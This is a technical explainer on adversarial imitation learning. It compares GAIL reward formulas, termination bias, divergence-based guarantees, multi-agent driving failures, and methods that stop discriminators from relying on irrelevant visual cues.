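The always-positive reward clearly failed. The perfect score of log D on Empty is weak evidence of imitation, because a constant penalty solved Empty without any demonstrations. It is less certain that the log-odds beat log D. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, so the gap between 97 and 93 per cent is two or three episodes out of 60.

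The absorbing state plausibly gave weak results because all endings lead to it. If most of the return comes from being there, the agent has little incentive to prefer one ending over another. But Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm, and found it slow to learn, which could also explain the results.

Their argument also assumes an ideal discriminator, which obscures a weakness of the log-odds. A real discriminator compares the expert with the current learner, and the average log-odds of the best such discriminator over the learner's own pairs are always zero or negative. On the three-lane road the average is −0.65. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noticed that the log-odds are mostly negative early in training, when the learner is easy to recognise, and that agents respond by ending episodes early. The formula is therefore "neutral"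 in that it can produce rewards of either sign, but the rewards a learner receives can still be mostly negative.

In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) report the same problem in a driving simulator that removes vehicles when they crash or leave the road. They use the log-odds as the reward, and because its average is negative, agents often end the episode as fast as possible. Earlier work added a constant of 5 to every reward to prevent this. Konstantinidis and colleagues argue that a fixed constant makes comparisons unfair, because a better discriminator recognises the learner more easily and gives lower rewards, which leaves the agent with less reason to avoid crashing. They instead recompute the constant in each round to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

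They say the constant encourages survival without changing which behaviour is best according to the discriminator. That is true if all episodes have the same length, but the constant is useful here because their lengths differ. It amounts to a hand-added bonus for not crashing. This is probably harmless for driving, since recorded drivers almost never crash, but it means the policy's robustness no longer comes from the demonstrations alone.

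Making every episode the same length also avoids the bias. The documentation for the imitation library recommends this, and by default the library does not train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. According to the documentation, some common test tasks can be solved by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward", and absorbing states do not fix this because the way an episode ends still reveals information about the task. They only let all algorithms exploit that information equally.

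### Which formula works best

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest comparison in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robot tasks while randomly varying dozens of design choices. They compared the first three formulas in the table above and a fourth, −h·eʰ, where h is the log-odds. The fourth, from a method called FAIRL, did much worse than the others, so they dropped it after the first round of experiments. They suspect its exponential term produces extreme values. On the three-lane road, the formula gives 0.32, −2.62 and 0.35, and the negative reward falls on the lane the expert prefers. FAIRL's designers argued that the formula would make the policy spread out first and then narrow to cover the expert's behaviour.

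In five of the ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better. Without absorbing states, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these tasks. With absorbing states, its advantage disappeared, and Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning had come from the sign of the reward. This is a good reason to distrust older results that used the formula on such tasks without a correction.

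With absorbing states, the log-odds reward did best on every task whose demonstrations came from a trained agent, and log D was only marginally worse. On the two tasks with human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) did best. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because the mismatch that −log(1 − D) reduces is bounded, so the penalty for failing to match a human exactly stays finite. They warn against drawing general conclusions from two tasks. The human demonstrations also varied in length, because people could stop when they judged the task complete, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps.

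Smaller comparisons give different rankings. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used the log-odds for GAIL because of the bias and tuned each method with the same budget on four simulated robots. FAIRL, which did clearly worst in the larger study, scored higher on average than GAIL on three of the four robots. With only five training runs per method and large differences between runs, they found no clear winner among the adversarial methods.

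Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a better formula automatically. A language model proposed 200 candidates, and each was scored by how closely a policy trained with it matched the expert in a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. The winner was

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,D\,\left[\tanh(h)+1\right]$$

This reward lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.25 when D is 0.5. On the three-lane road its values are 0.006, 0.64 and 0.07, so behaviour that is clearly the learner's gets almost no reward.

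On simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, the log-odds did slightly better than −log(1 − D), and the new formula had a higher mean score than either. On two other simplified games, where episodes vary in length, the log-odds and log D did poorly, probably because of termination bias. The new formula clearly beat all the older ones there, but it is never negative and a player has to stay alive to score in these games, so survival bias may have helped it.

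That cannot be the whole explanation, because D is also always positive and did worse than the new formula on Space Invaders. Chirra and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each formula rewards poor behaviour. They associate log-odds of about −2 with nearly random play. A step at that level earns 24 per cent as much as a step at D = 0.5 if the reward is D, 18 per cent under −log(1 − D), and less than 1 per cent under the new formula. An agent trained with the new formula therefore gains much less by surviving through random play. The advantage still depends on how the discriminator is regularised (restrained from overfitting). Across the three games, the new formula beat −log(1 − D) with three of five regularisation methods and lost with the other two.

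## Why a reward that differs from the true one can still lead to expert behaviour

The surrogate reward changes whenever the learner changes, and its size depends on the formula the programmer picked, so it can hardly be the true reward. Training on it can still produce a policy that does as well as the expert under the true reward. The explanation starts with how a return is calculated.

### Equal visits, equal return

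In terms of the shares p_π(s, a), which are the occupancy measure rescaled to sum to 1, a policy's return is

$$R(\pi, r) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} p_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Equal shares therefore mean equal returns under every reward of this form.

An approximate match gives an approximate guarantee. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$R(\pi_E, r) - R(\pi, r) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\left(p_E - p_\pi\right) r \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{1-\gamma}$$

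TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. To match the expert, the learner would have to spend this fraction of its time elsewhere. The worst case is a true reward of 1 wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and 0 everywhere else. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a bound twice as large for rewards between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide.

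On the three-lane road, the expert spends 10, 80 and 10 per cent of its time in the three lanes, and the learner spends 50, 30 and 20 per cent. To match the expert, the learner would have to move half its time into the centre lane, so TV is 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, so the gap between their returns is at most 0.5 × 10 = 5. The gap is exactly 5 if the true reward is 1 in the centre lane and 0 in the others, because the expert then earns 8 and the learner 3. At a TV of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.2.

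The bound scales with the range of the reward. If a crash has a reward of −1,000 and everything else has a reward between 0 and 1, a total variation distance of 0.02 allows a loss of about 200.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that carry much weight in the discounted return. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated highway drivers with γ = 0.95 and then fine-tuned them with γ = 0.99. At ten steps a second, these values correspond to about two seconds and ten seconds, so the guarantee mostly concerns the near future.

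In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) derive a bound for behavioural cloning that contains the square of this factor, and they give an example in which the square is unavoidable. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 100 and its square is 10,000. This comparison overstates the advantage of adversarial imitation, because the two bounds start from different errors. The cloning bound starts from errors in the expert's own states, while the adversarial bound starts from a mismatch between the learner's and the expert's visits, which already includes the effects of drifting off course. A clone with tiny errors per action can have a large mismatch in visits. Adversarial imitation lets the learner practise in the environment and reduce that mismatch directly. Xu and colleagues say their result does not mean that GAIL is better overall.

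### The surrogate as a downhill direction

The learner still needs some way to bring its shares closer to the expert's. GAIL does this by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\sum p_E\log\frac{p_E}{m} + \tfrac12\sum p_\pi\log\frac{p_\pi}{m}, \qquad m=\tfrac12(p_E+p_\pi)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when the two distributions are equal and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. Ho and Ermon leave out the two factors of ½ in its definition, so their value is twice as large. Training the discriminator also gives an estimate of JS, because the lowest loss any discriminator can reach is 2 log 2 − 2 JS. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) notes that reaching this minimum requires a discriminator of unlimited capacity. On the three-lane road, JS is 0.14, so the lowest possible loss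 is 1.11, compared with 1.39 for guessing.

Now increase the learner's share of one pair slightly. Differentiating JS, the terms that come from *m* cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JS}}{\partial p_\pi(s,a)} = \tfrac12\log\frac{p_\pi}{m} = \tfrac12\log\left(1-D^*\right)+\tfrac12\log 2$$

where D* is the output of the best discriminator. The GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), is therefore twice the rate at which the divergence falls as the learner visits a pair more often, plus log 2. The constant makes no difference if all episodes have the same length, because the learner can gain share in one place only by giving it up in another. (When episodes vary in length, the same constant contributes to survival bias.)

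In the three-lane example, the reward was 0.18 in the left lane and 1.30 in the centre, a difference of 1.12. Moving one per cent of the learner's time from left to centre should lower the JS divergence by half of 0.01 × 1.12, or 0.0056. Recomputing the divergence from the new shares of time gives a drop of 0.0055.

A small reinforcement learning step on a frozen surrogate is thus a small step downhill on the divergence. The log-odds reward works in the same way for a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the learner to the expert:

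$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum p_\pi\log\frac{p_\pi}{p_E}, \qquad -\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial p_\pi(s,a)} = \log\frac{p_E}{p_\pi} - 1$$

The logarithm on the right is the log-odds of the best discriminator. This divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the learner ever does something the expert never does.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats all of this as one procedure: choose a convex function of the occupancy measure, differentiate it, and use the negative of the derivative as the reward. If the function is half the squared distance between the learner's shares and the expert's, the reward is the expert's share minus the learner's, or −0.4, 0.5 and −0.1 on the three-lane road. The paper also shows that Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithms are descent methods of this kind, so the idea predates the use of a discriminator.

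The surrogate reward can rank behaviours differently from the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 in the left lane, 1 in the centre and 0 on the right. The surrogate is lowest on the left because the learner overuses that lane most. Moving some of the learner's time from left to right would reduce both the divergence and the true return. But once the learner spends the same share of its time in each lane as the expert, it earns 8.5, the same as the expert, even if its return fell along the way.

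The direction is also valid only locally. A learner that fully maximised the frozen surrogate would always drive in the centre lane, overshooting the expert's 80 per cent. Zahavy and colleagues prove that no fixed reward is enough for some goals, because every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy and some goals require a mixture. The three-lane expert is an example if the driver can choose any lane at any time. A reward that favours one lane makes it best to stay there, and a reward that is equal in all lanes makes every policy equally good. Their algorithm keeps changing the reward, and their guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, which may be better than the last policy.

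### The game behind the method

Ho and Ermon reached the same objective from inverse reinforcement learning. They imagined doing the job in two stages. The first stage finds the reward under which the expert beats every other policy by the widest margin:

$$\max_r\;\; \mathbb{E}_{E}[r] \;-\; \max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi)\Big) \;-\; \psi(r)$$

Here the expectations are discounted totals, and ψ(r) penalizes some rewards. H(π) is the policy's entropy, the discounted total of −log π(a|s), which is higher for more random policies. Ho and Ermon use costs instead of rewards, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs. The second stage runs reinforcement learning on the reward from the first stage, with the same entropy bonus.

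Their Proposition 3.2 gives the policy that comes out of the second stage. It is the one that minimises

$$-H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi), \qquad \psi^*(x)=\max_r\Big[\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big]$$

The convex conjugate ψ* is the maximum, over all rewards, of the expert's return minus the learner's return minus the penalty ψ. The two stages together therefore match the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's, and one can do this directly without settling on a reward. The penalty determines how the mismatch is measured.

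Corollary 3.2.1 covers a constant penalty. If the learner's occupancy measure differs from the expert's anywhere, some reward gives the expert a higher return, and scaling up that reward makes the expert's lead arbitrarily large. The mismatch is therefore finite only when the learner matches the expert exactly. In the proof, the rewards are Lagrange multipliers for the problem of finding the most random policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. Each state-action pair's reward is the multiplier needed to hold the learner to the expert's frequency for that pair, and it need not equal the value that the expert places on the pair.

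Other penalties give other methods. If the penalty is zero for weighted sums of known features with weights of length at most 1, and infinite for everything else, the result is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an entropy bonus. GAIL's penalty allows any reward that is positive everywhere:

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_E\left[\,r-\log\left(1-e^{-r}\right)\right]$$

After subtracting the penalty, a reward of r on an expert pair contributes log(1 − e⁻ʳ) to the expert's lead. This is −2.35 at r = 0.1 and −0.01 at r = 5, so rewards near zero on the expert's own behaviour are costly, while raising an already large reward gains almost nothing. Writing r as −log(1 − D) turns the quantity inside the maximum into

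$$\mathbb{E}_E[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_E[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)]$$

The right side is the negative of the discriminator's loss, apart from a factor of 1 − γ. Training the discriminator is therefore the same as searching for the reward that most favours the expert, and the resulting mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

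The learner minimizes this quantity and the discriminator maximizes it. The quantity is convex in the learner's occupancy measure and concave in the reward, which guarantees a saddle point, a pair of policy and reward in which neither can be improved by changing it alone. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward, and reinforcement learning on that reward then finds the policy, whereas GAIL searches for both at once.

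At a saddle point the policy is a best response to the reward, but other policies may be too. GAIL without entropy is the extreme case. When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator D outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every state-action pair gets a reward of 0.69 and every policy is a best response. Adding an entropy term removes this tie because entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so only one policy can maximise reward plus entropy.

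In the three-lane road example, suppose the driver chooses a lane afresh at each step and receives the entropy bonus. The best policy then chooses each lane with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. A reward of log 8, about 2.08, in the centre and 0 in the other lanes produces exactly the expert's 10, 80 and 10 per cent, so a fixed reward can make a mixed policy optimal. The centre's reward is the log of how many times more often the expert chooses it than either other lane, whatever the expert's reason.

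With GAIL's penalty, the entropy bonus makes the policy more random than the expert's. Ho and Ermon set the bonus's weight to zero on every task except Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. With a weight of zero, an exact match with the expert is still the unique minimum of the divergence, but nothing in the final reward keeps the policy there, so if it drifts, only retraining the discriminator can correct it.

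### Where the assumptions can fail

The argument assumes that the true reward depends only on the discriminator's inputs, that training reaches the optimum, and that the policy is used in the environment where it was trained, with any other agents behaving as they did in training.

Equal occupancy guarantees equal return only if the reward depends solely on the inputs that were matched. The three-lane discriminator's only input is the lane. One driver might change lanes twice in a trip and another might weave constantly, yet both could spend 10, 80 and 10 per cent of their time in the three lanes. A true reward that penalises lane changes would give the two drivers different returns, but the discriminator could not tell them apart.

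The discriminator must also be able to use those inputs. In the extreme case given by Xu and colleagues, its class contains only constant functions, so it can't distinguish between any two policies, however different their returns. Their guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of functions that the discriminator's network can represent, plus a constant. If each of those functions has similar averages for expert and learner, then so does a weighted sum of a few of them. The bound on the difference in true return grows with the total size of the weights, so a richer class makes it tighter but is harder to estimate from limited data.

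This qualifies Kuefler and colleagues' claim. The trained surrogate can differ from the true reward, but the family of functions it comes from should be able to express the true reward or something close to it.

Inexact training is a bigger problem than the discriminator's loss might suggest. A standard inequality, which Xu and colleagues also use, gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}} \;=\; \sqrt{2\log 2-\text{lowest loss}}$$

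If the best discriminator's loss is 1.376, only 0.01 below guessing, TV can still be as high as 0.1, which allows a gap of a tenth of the maximum return. Guaranteeing a TV of 0.02 requires a loss within 0.0004 of guessing, a difference that training noise could easily hide. A real discriminator may also be worse than the best one, so a loss near 1.39 could simply mean that it has learned little. The expert's shares also come from a finite set of recordings, so even a perfect match to them could differ from the expert's true shares.

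Convexity is lost once a neural network represents the policy. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) describes this situation, in which the imitation objective is convex in the occupancy measure but generally not in the policy, and the learner can change the occupancy measure only by changing the policy. Suppose one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a driver who goes left on half the trips and right on the other half, but averaging their steering commands gives a driver who hits the obstacle. A learner that adjusts network weights in small steps can therefore get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

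The duality proof covers only finite sets of states and actions. One reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper found it unclear whether the theory carries over entirely to continuous spaces, which most of the experiments use. Another called the proof of the corollary "quite sloppy" and asked for the standard conditions of strong duality, but neither reviewer claimed that the result was wrong.

The occupancy measure depends on both the policy and the environment. If the road changes, a policy that matched the expert on the old road may reach states where its training did not constrain it, so the guarantee does not extend to changed environments.

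Even if every assumption holds, the learner only becomes as good as its demonstrator. If the true reward is 1 in the centre lane and 0 elsewhere, the three-lane expert earns 8 out of 10, and so does a perfect imitator. A learner that always stayed in the centre would earn 10, but the retrained discriminator would then push it back towards 8 because the method cannot distinguish the expert's mistakes from its skill.

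### When other drivers respond

The assumption of a fixed environment is harder to maintain in traffic, because other drivers are part of the environment and they react. Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeat the claim about the surrogate almost word for word, but add that GAIL prevents errors from compounding "provided that the training and testing environments are identical". A policy that learns to drive one car among recorded ones does not meet this condition when it later controls many cars at once. Each car is then surrounded by cars that make the policy's small errors instead of driving like the recorded humans, and one car's error can lead to errors in the next.

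*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that the performance of such a policy "deteriorates rapidly" as it controls more cars. A version trained while controlling many cars declined much more gradually. Its training added ten cars every 200 rounds and used 100 cars in the final phase. All the cars share one policy, so during training it encounters traffic created by its own driving.

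Training agents together does not help against an agent that deliberately deviates. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) considers a navigation app that learns to recommend routes from an earlier version's recommendations. If all drivers obey, matching the old app's occupancy measure gives every driver the same return as before. But a driver in a hurry may ignore the advice. The paper defines regret as the most that any agent could gain by deviating, and constructs a game in which the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, but its regret exceeds the expert's by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game.

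The match doesn't help because it covers only states that the expert visits. In their game, a deviation leads to a state that never occurs when everyone obeys. The expert's response there would make the deviation unprofitable, but the recordings don't include that response. Similarly, suppose human drivers on a motorway close the gap when someone tries to jump a queue, so nobody tries and the recordings show only an orderly queue. A learned driver could match the recordings perfectly and still let every queue-jumper in.

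This matters for testing autonomous vehicles, one of the main uses of simulated drivers. A vehicle under test may well behave in ways that no recorded driver did. In that case, the match with the recordings gives little assurance that the simulated drivers will respond as humans would.

Bergerault and colleagues extended the result to Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the experts visit every state, an exact match of their states and actions recovers their equilibrium. If they miss some states, a player's gain from deviating can be proportional to 1/(1 − γ) even when the match is exact.

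Matching states without actions can fail even when the experts visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues show this with a cooperative game that has two players and three states. The experts choose the same action as each other and earn an average of 2/3 per step. Players following the learned policy visit each state as often as the experts do, but they choose different actions from each other and earn −1 per step. This rules out a general guarantee for methods that compare only states, such as the score-matching method of Wu and colleagues.

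An imperfect match is even harder to interpret. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest possible gain from deviating, given the size of the mismatch, is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when the game's rules and rewards are fully known. No efficient algorithm is known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

The gain from deviating has a usable upper bound when each expert's strategy is the best one whatever the others do. For *n* players and a cloning error of ε in each player's action probabilities, no player can gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ)² by deviating. With two players, an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4 and the largest conceivable gain is 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 400, which rules nothing out because the largest conceivable gain is 200. Driving rarely meets the condition on the experts' strategies, since the best moment to change lanes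 depends on what the neighbouring cars do.

The uniqueness argument also weakens with several agents. In *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) extended GAIL to this setting and had to assume that the learned rewards have only one equilibrium of maximum entropy. With a single agent this is automatic because the set of best policies is convex, but the set of Nash equilibria may not be. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, but every driver choosing the left 70 per cent of the time is not, because each would do better by always choosing the left.

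Tang and colleagues offer two remedies, and both need information that a fixed set of recordings may lack. One requires the experts to visit every state with some minimum frequency. The other requires asking an expert what to do after a deviation, and the drivers in the NGSIM recordings can't be asked.

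## Which features the discriminator uses to tell expert from learner

Equal visits guarantee an equal return only for rewards that depend solely on the discriminator's inputs. Adding inputs, such as whole camera images, extends the guarantee to more rewards, but the discriminator can lower its loss by using any difference between the recordings and the learner's data, even one unrelated to the task. If the recording camera gives every image a slight blue tint and the simulator does not, the discriminator can classify every frame correctly from the tint alone.

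Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explain why this problem tends to grow during training. At first the learner acts almost at random, so the discriminator can identify it by its behaviour. Later the learner often succeeds, and its behaviour no longer distinguishes it well from the expert. The discriminator can then reduce its loss further only by using irrelevant features, so the reward gets worse as the learner improves.

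In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to learn to lift a banana-shaped object from 50 demonstrations. The discriminator received camera images, but the policy received the state directly, which isolated the effect of the reward. Plain GAIL overfitted from the beginning and the arm learned nothing. GAIL worked better when the images were randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured. Even then, the discriminator kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on but recognised fewer and fewer of the held-out expert demonstrations.

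An irrelevant cue such as lighting can change the reward on the three-lane road. Suppose lighting is unrelated to lane choice, and all of the learner's frames have lighting that occurs in only one recorded frame in a hundred. The density ratio for the learner's frames is then a hundredth of its earlier value in every lane. Under −log(1 − D), the centre lane's lead over the left lane shrinks from 1.12 to 0.02. Under the log-odds, the lead stays at 2.59, but the reward for every step falls by 4.6, which gives the learner a strong incentive to end the episode early. If no recorded frame has the learner's lighting, the best D is 0 in every lane, so no formula based on D can rank the lanes.

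These figures assume a perfect discriminator. When a real network already classifies nearly every frame correctly by its lighting, learning about lanes improves its accuracy very little.

### Memorised starting positions

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues point out that an image generator controls every pixel, so it can correct any difference the discriminator finds. A robot's policy cannot change the lighting or the objects' starting positions.

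In the main test, a simulated arm had to lift a red block after training on 100 human demonstrations. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, for which the task is solved. An improved version of GAIL ended practice episodes soon after the learner seemed to succeed, which kept successful frames rare in the learner's data. It scored about 165. Adding two more blocks that played no part in the task reduced the score to about 30. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations.

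A control experiment supports this explanation. When practice episodes started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, those positions no longer identified the learner, and GAIL did much better. The discriminator's output also approached 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on but was below 0.5 on 25 new ones, so it classified new recordings of the expert as the learner's.

To test a reward that perfectly separates expert from learner, the researchers gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame 0. On the simple lifting task, this earned about half the score of their method. The learner could still learn something, probably because it also trained on stored demonstrations, which carried the reward of 1. With the extra blocks, the arm did not learn the task.

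Behavioural cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them. It never has to tell expert from learner, so a cue harms it only if the cue predicts the expert's actions. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) tests cloning-style methods for this weakness by drawing icons on driving-simulator images and making the icons depend on the expert's action.

### Limiting the information the discriminator receives

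Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, put an encoder in front of the classifier. It turns each input x into a noisy code z, and the classifier receives only the code. Training limits the mutual information between x and z, which measures how much the code reveals about the input:

$$I(x;z)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(E(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\right)\right]\;\le\; I_c$$

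Here E(z|x) is the distribution of codes for one input, and the middle expression is zero if every input produces the same standard noise. Identifying a sample's source takes one bit, so a limit below one bit rules out perfect classification. Peng and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 and enforced it by adjusting the penalty's weight during training.

In tests of the method, a simulated humanoid imitated motion-capture clips, with one demonstration per skill. The table gives the average joint error in radians. The gradient penalty, another common restraint, discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output.

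| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Information limit | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Motion-capture data describe little except the body's movement, so these gains probably come more from a smoother reward than from ignoring irrelevant cues. A second test, on video, is more relevant here. The humanoid learned to run from a video clip with the information limit, but not with GAIL or a reward based on pixel differences. With the limit, the pixels that most affected the discriminator's output formed coherent patches around the character. However, the video was synthetic, and real footage contains far more irrelevant detail.

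Setting the limit with a heavy fixed penalty sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy. A light penalty gave the same results as GAIL.

The method limits how much information gets through, but not which information. If a colour tint is easier to encode than a posture, the tint could take up all the information the limit allows. Żołna and colleagues make this objection to general-purpose regularisation, and add that the discriminator in their block task must be able to detect block positions to be useful. But one crude restriction, using a small classifier on top of a fixed, random network, did help in that task. It performed reasonably well with the extra blocks, though not as well as their own method.

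### Treating the learner's data as unlabelled

Xu and Denil leave the inputs alone and change what the labels mean. Standard training treats everything the learner does as a negative example, even when it succeeds. They instead assume that a share η of the learner's data is as good as the expert's and that the rest is failure:

$$p_\pi = \eta\,p_E + (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{fail}}$$

The loss on the failures can then be estimated without identifying them, by taking the loss on all the learner's data and subtracting η times the same loss on the expert's data. With D as the probability of success, the full loss is

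$$L = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[\log D] + \max\Big(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-D)]\Big)$$

where β is a small allowance. The expression −log(1 − D) is also GAIL's reward, so the second term compares the learner's average reward with η times the expert's. A flexible network could make this difference hugely negative by separating the two sources perfectly. When it falls below −β, the algorithm reverses the update, which raises the learner's rewards relative to the expert's. This stops the discriminator from giving everything the learner does a reward near zero.

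On the lifting task, the method came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than GAIL. The discriminator classified all held-out demonstrations as successes throughout training, but almost none of the held-out failures. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, the method clearly beat GAIL but did not reach the best possible performance.

The drawback is that someone has to choose η. The discriminator classifies everything as failure if η is too low and as success if it is too high. The best value for lifting was 0.5. The true share should rise as the learner improves, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and left a better treatment to later work.

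They also changed the shapes of irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the practice environment. Strictly speaking, none of the learner's images then came from the expert's distribution, which violates the assumption behind the loss, but the method still beat GAIL. The method requires some of the learner's frames to score well, and which frames do so depends on what the network happens to treat as similar to the demonstrations.

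The assumption suits tasks with a clear notion of success. It suits highway driving less well, because the recordings contain ordinary driving, good and bad, and a realistic driver model should reproduce both.

### Weighting the reward by coverage

A discriminator's output is least reliable where there are few demonstrations. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, multiply it by a confidence score:

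$$r(s,a) = D(s,a)\,\exp\left(-\sigma\,\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\|^2\right)$$

Here f is a fixed random network, and f̂ is a second network trained to predict f's output on the expert's pairs. The prediction error is small near the demonstrations and usually large elsewhere, so unfamiliar behaviour gets almost no reward, even if the discriminator mistakes it for the expert's.

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the weighted reward scored 4,176, compared with 1,013 for standard GAIL and 4,821 for the expert. Most of the gain came from replacing −log(1 − D) with D, which scored 3,413 without weighting. These scores are for the best of five training runs, so they are weak evidence of how often training succeeds.

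The weighting made a larger difference in a moon-landing game with early termination switched off. GAIL scored 170 with its usual reward and −69 with D as the reward. The weighted version scored 257, slightly above the human expert's 254. GAIL's learner sometimes hovered at the landing site to collect more reward. The weighting reduced this survival bias but did not remove it, because the reward is still never negative. During training, the learner switched between landing and partly hovering.

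The method assumes that the demonstrations cover most good behaviour, because it gives little reward to a sensible action that nobody demonstrated. The confidence score also works poorly when data are sparse. When it was the only reward on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learner scored about zero, compared with 4,160 for the expert. The confidence score probably wouldn't help with a change in lighting either, since that could make every frame look unfamiliar.

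### Removing cues about the source

If an engineer can collect data that differ only in irrelevant ways, the discriminator can learn what to ignore. Żołna and colleagues use the first ten frames of each episode, before the expert or the learner has done anything useful. If the discriminator can tell the expert's early frames from the learner's, it must be using an irrelevant cue. Whenever its accuracy on these frames reaches 50 per cent, the training step reverses their loss so that the discriminator unlearns the cue.

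With the two extra blocks, this method scored about 180, compared with 30 for GAIL. It also solved the lifting task when the gripper in the demonstrations had a different colour. However, it cannot remove a cue that first appears later in an episode, and using more than 20 early frames gradually reduced performance. The method also relied on randomly distorting the images. Without these distortions, it scored only about 10 with the extra blocks.

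The differences are larger when the demonstrator has a different body or the camera is in a different place. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, recorded random behaviour in both the expert's and the learner's settings. They trained an encoder whose output for these images carries almost no information about which setting they came from. For images of the expert and the current learner, they allowed the output to carry just under one bit of information about which of the two an image showed.

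They tested this on a simulated arm reaching for a target, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 1. Tilting the camera by 14 degrees cut the score of an unrestricted discriminator from 0.99 to 0.20. Their method scored 0.97 without the tilt and 0.89 with it. Without the random-behaviour data, it scored 0.59 with the tilt. Each figure is the best score reached so far in a run, averaged over five runs, which makes every method look better than it is.

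Removing all information about the source would be a mistake. In a small example from the paper, each image consists of two binary digits, one identifying the setting and the other recording whether the agent is at its target. The expert is at the target in four of its six images and the learner in one of its six. Being at the target is therefore evidence that the image shows the expert, so an encoding that reveals nothing about the source must also hide whether the agent has reached the target. In the arm task with both a tilted camera and a different number of joints, tightening the limit on information about the source from 0.99 to 0.01 lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.58.

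Later results suggest that such methods do not transfer easily to new tasks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, compared five methods on 14 pairs of simulated bodies. When the learner had to balance two linked poles after watching an expert balance one, Cetin and Celiktutan's method scored 479 and Kim, Lee and colleagues' new method scored 9,359. Cetin and Celiktutan had reported near-expert scores on similar tasks, but with episodes of only 50 steps.

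The new method aligns single images before it compares sequences, and it had the highest average on 12 of the 14 pairs. It needs random behaviour from both bodies and some settings tuned for each environment. Its reward is higher for images that resemble later stages of the demonstrations, which assumes that later stages are closer to the goal. That is true of reaching a target or running forward, but not of driving in steady traffic, where later images are no closer to a goal than earlier ones.

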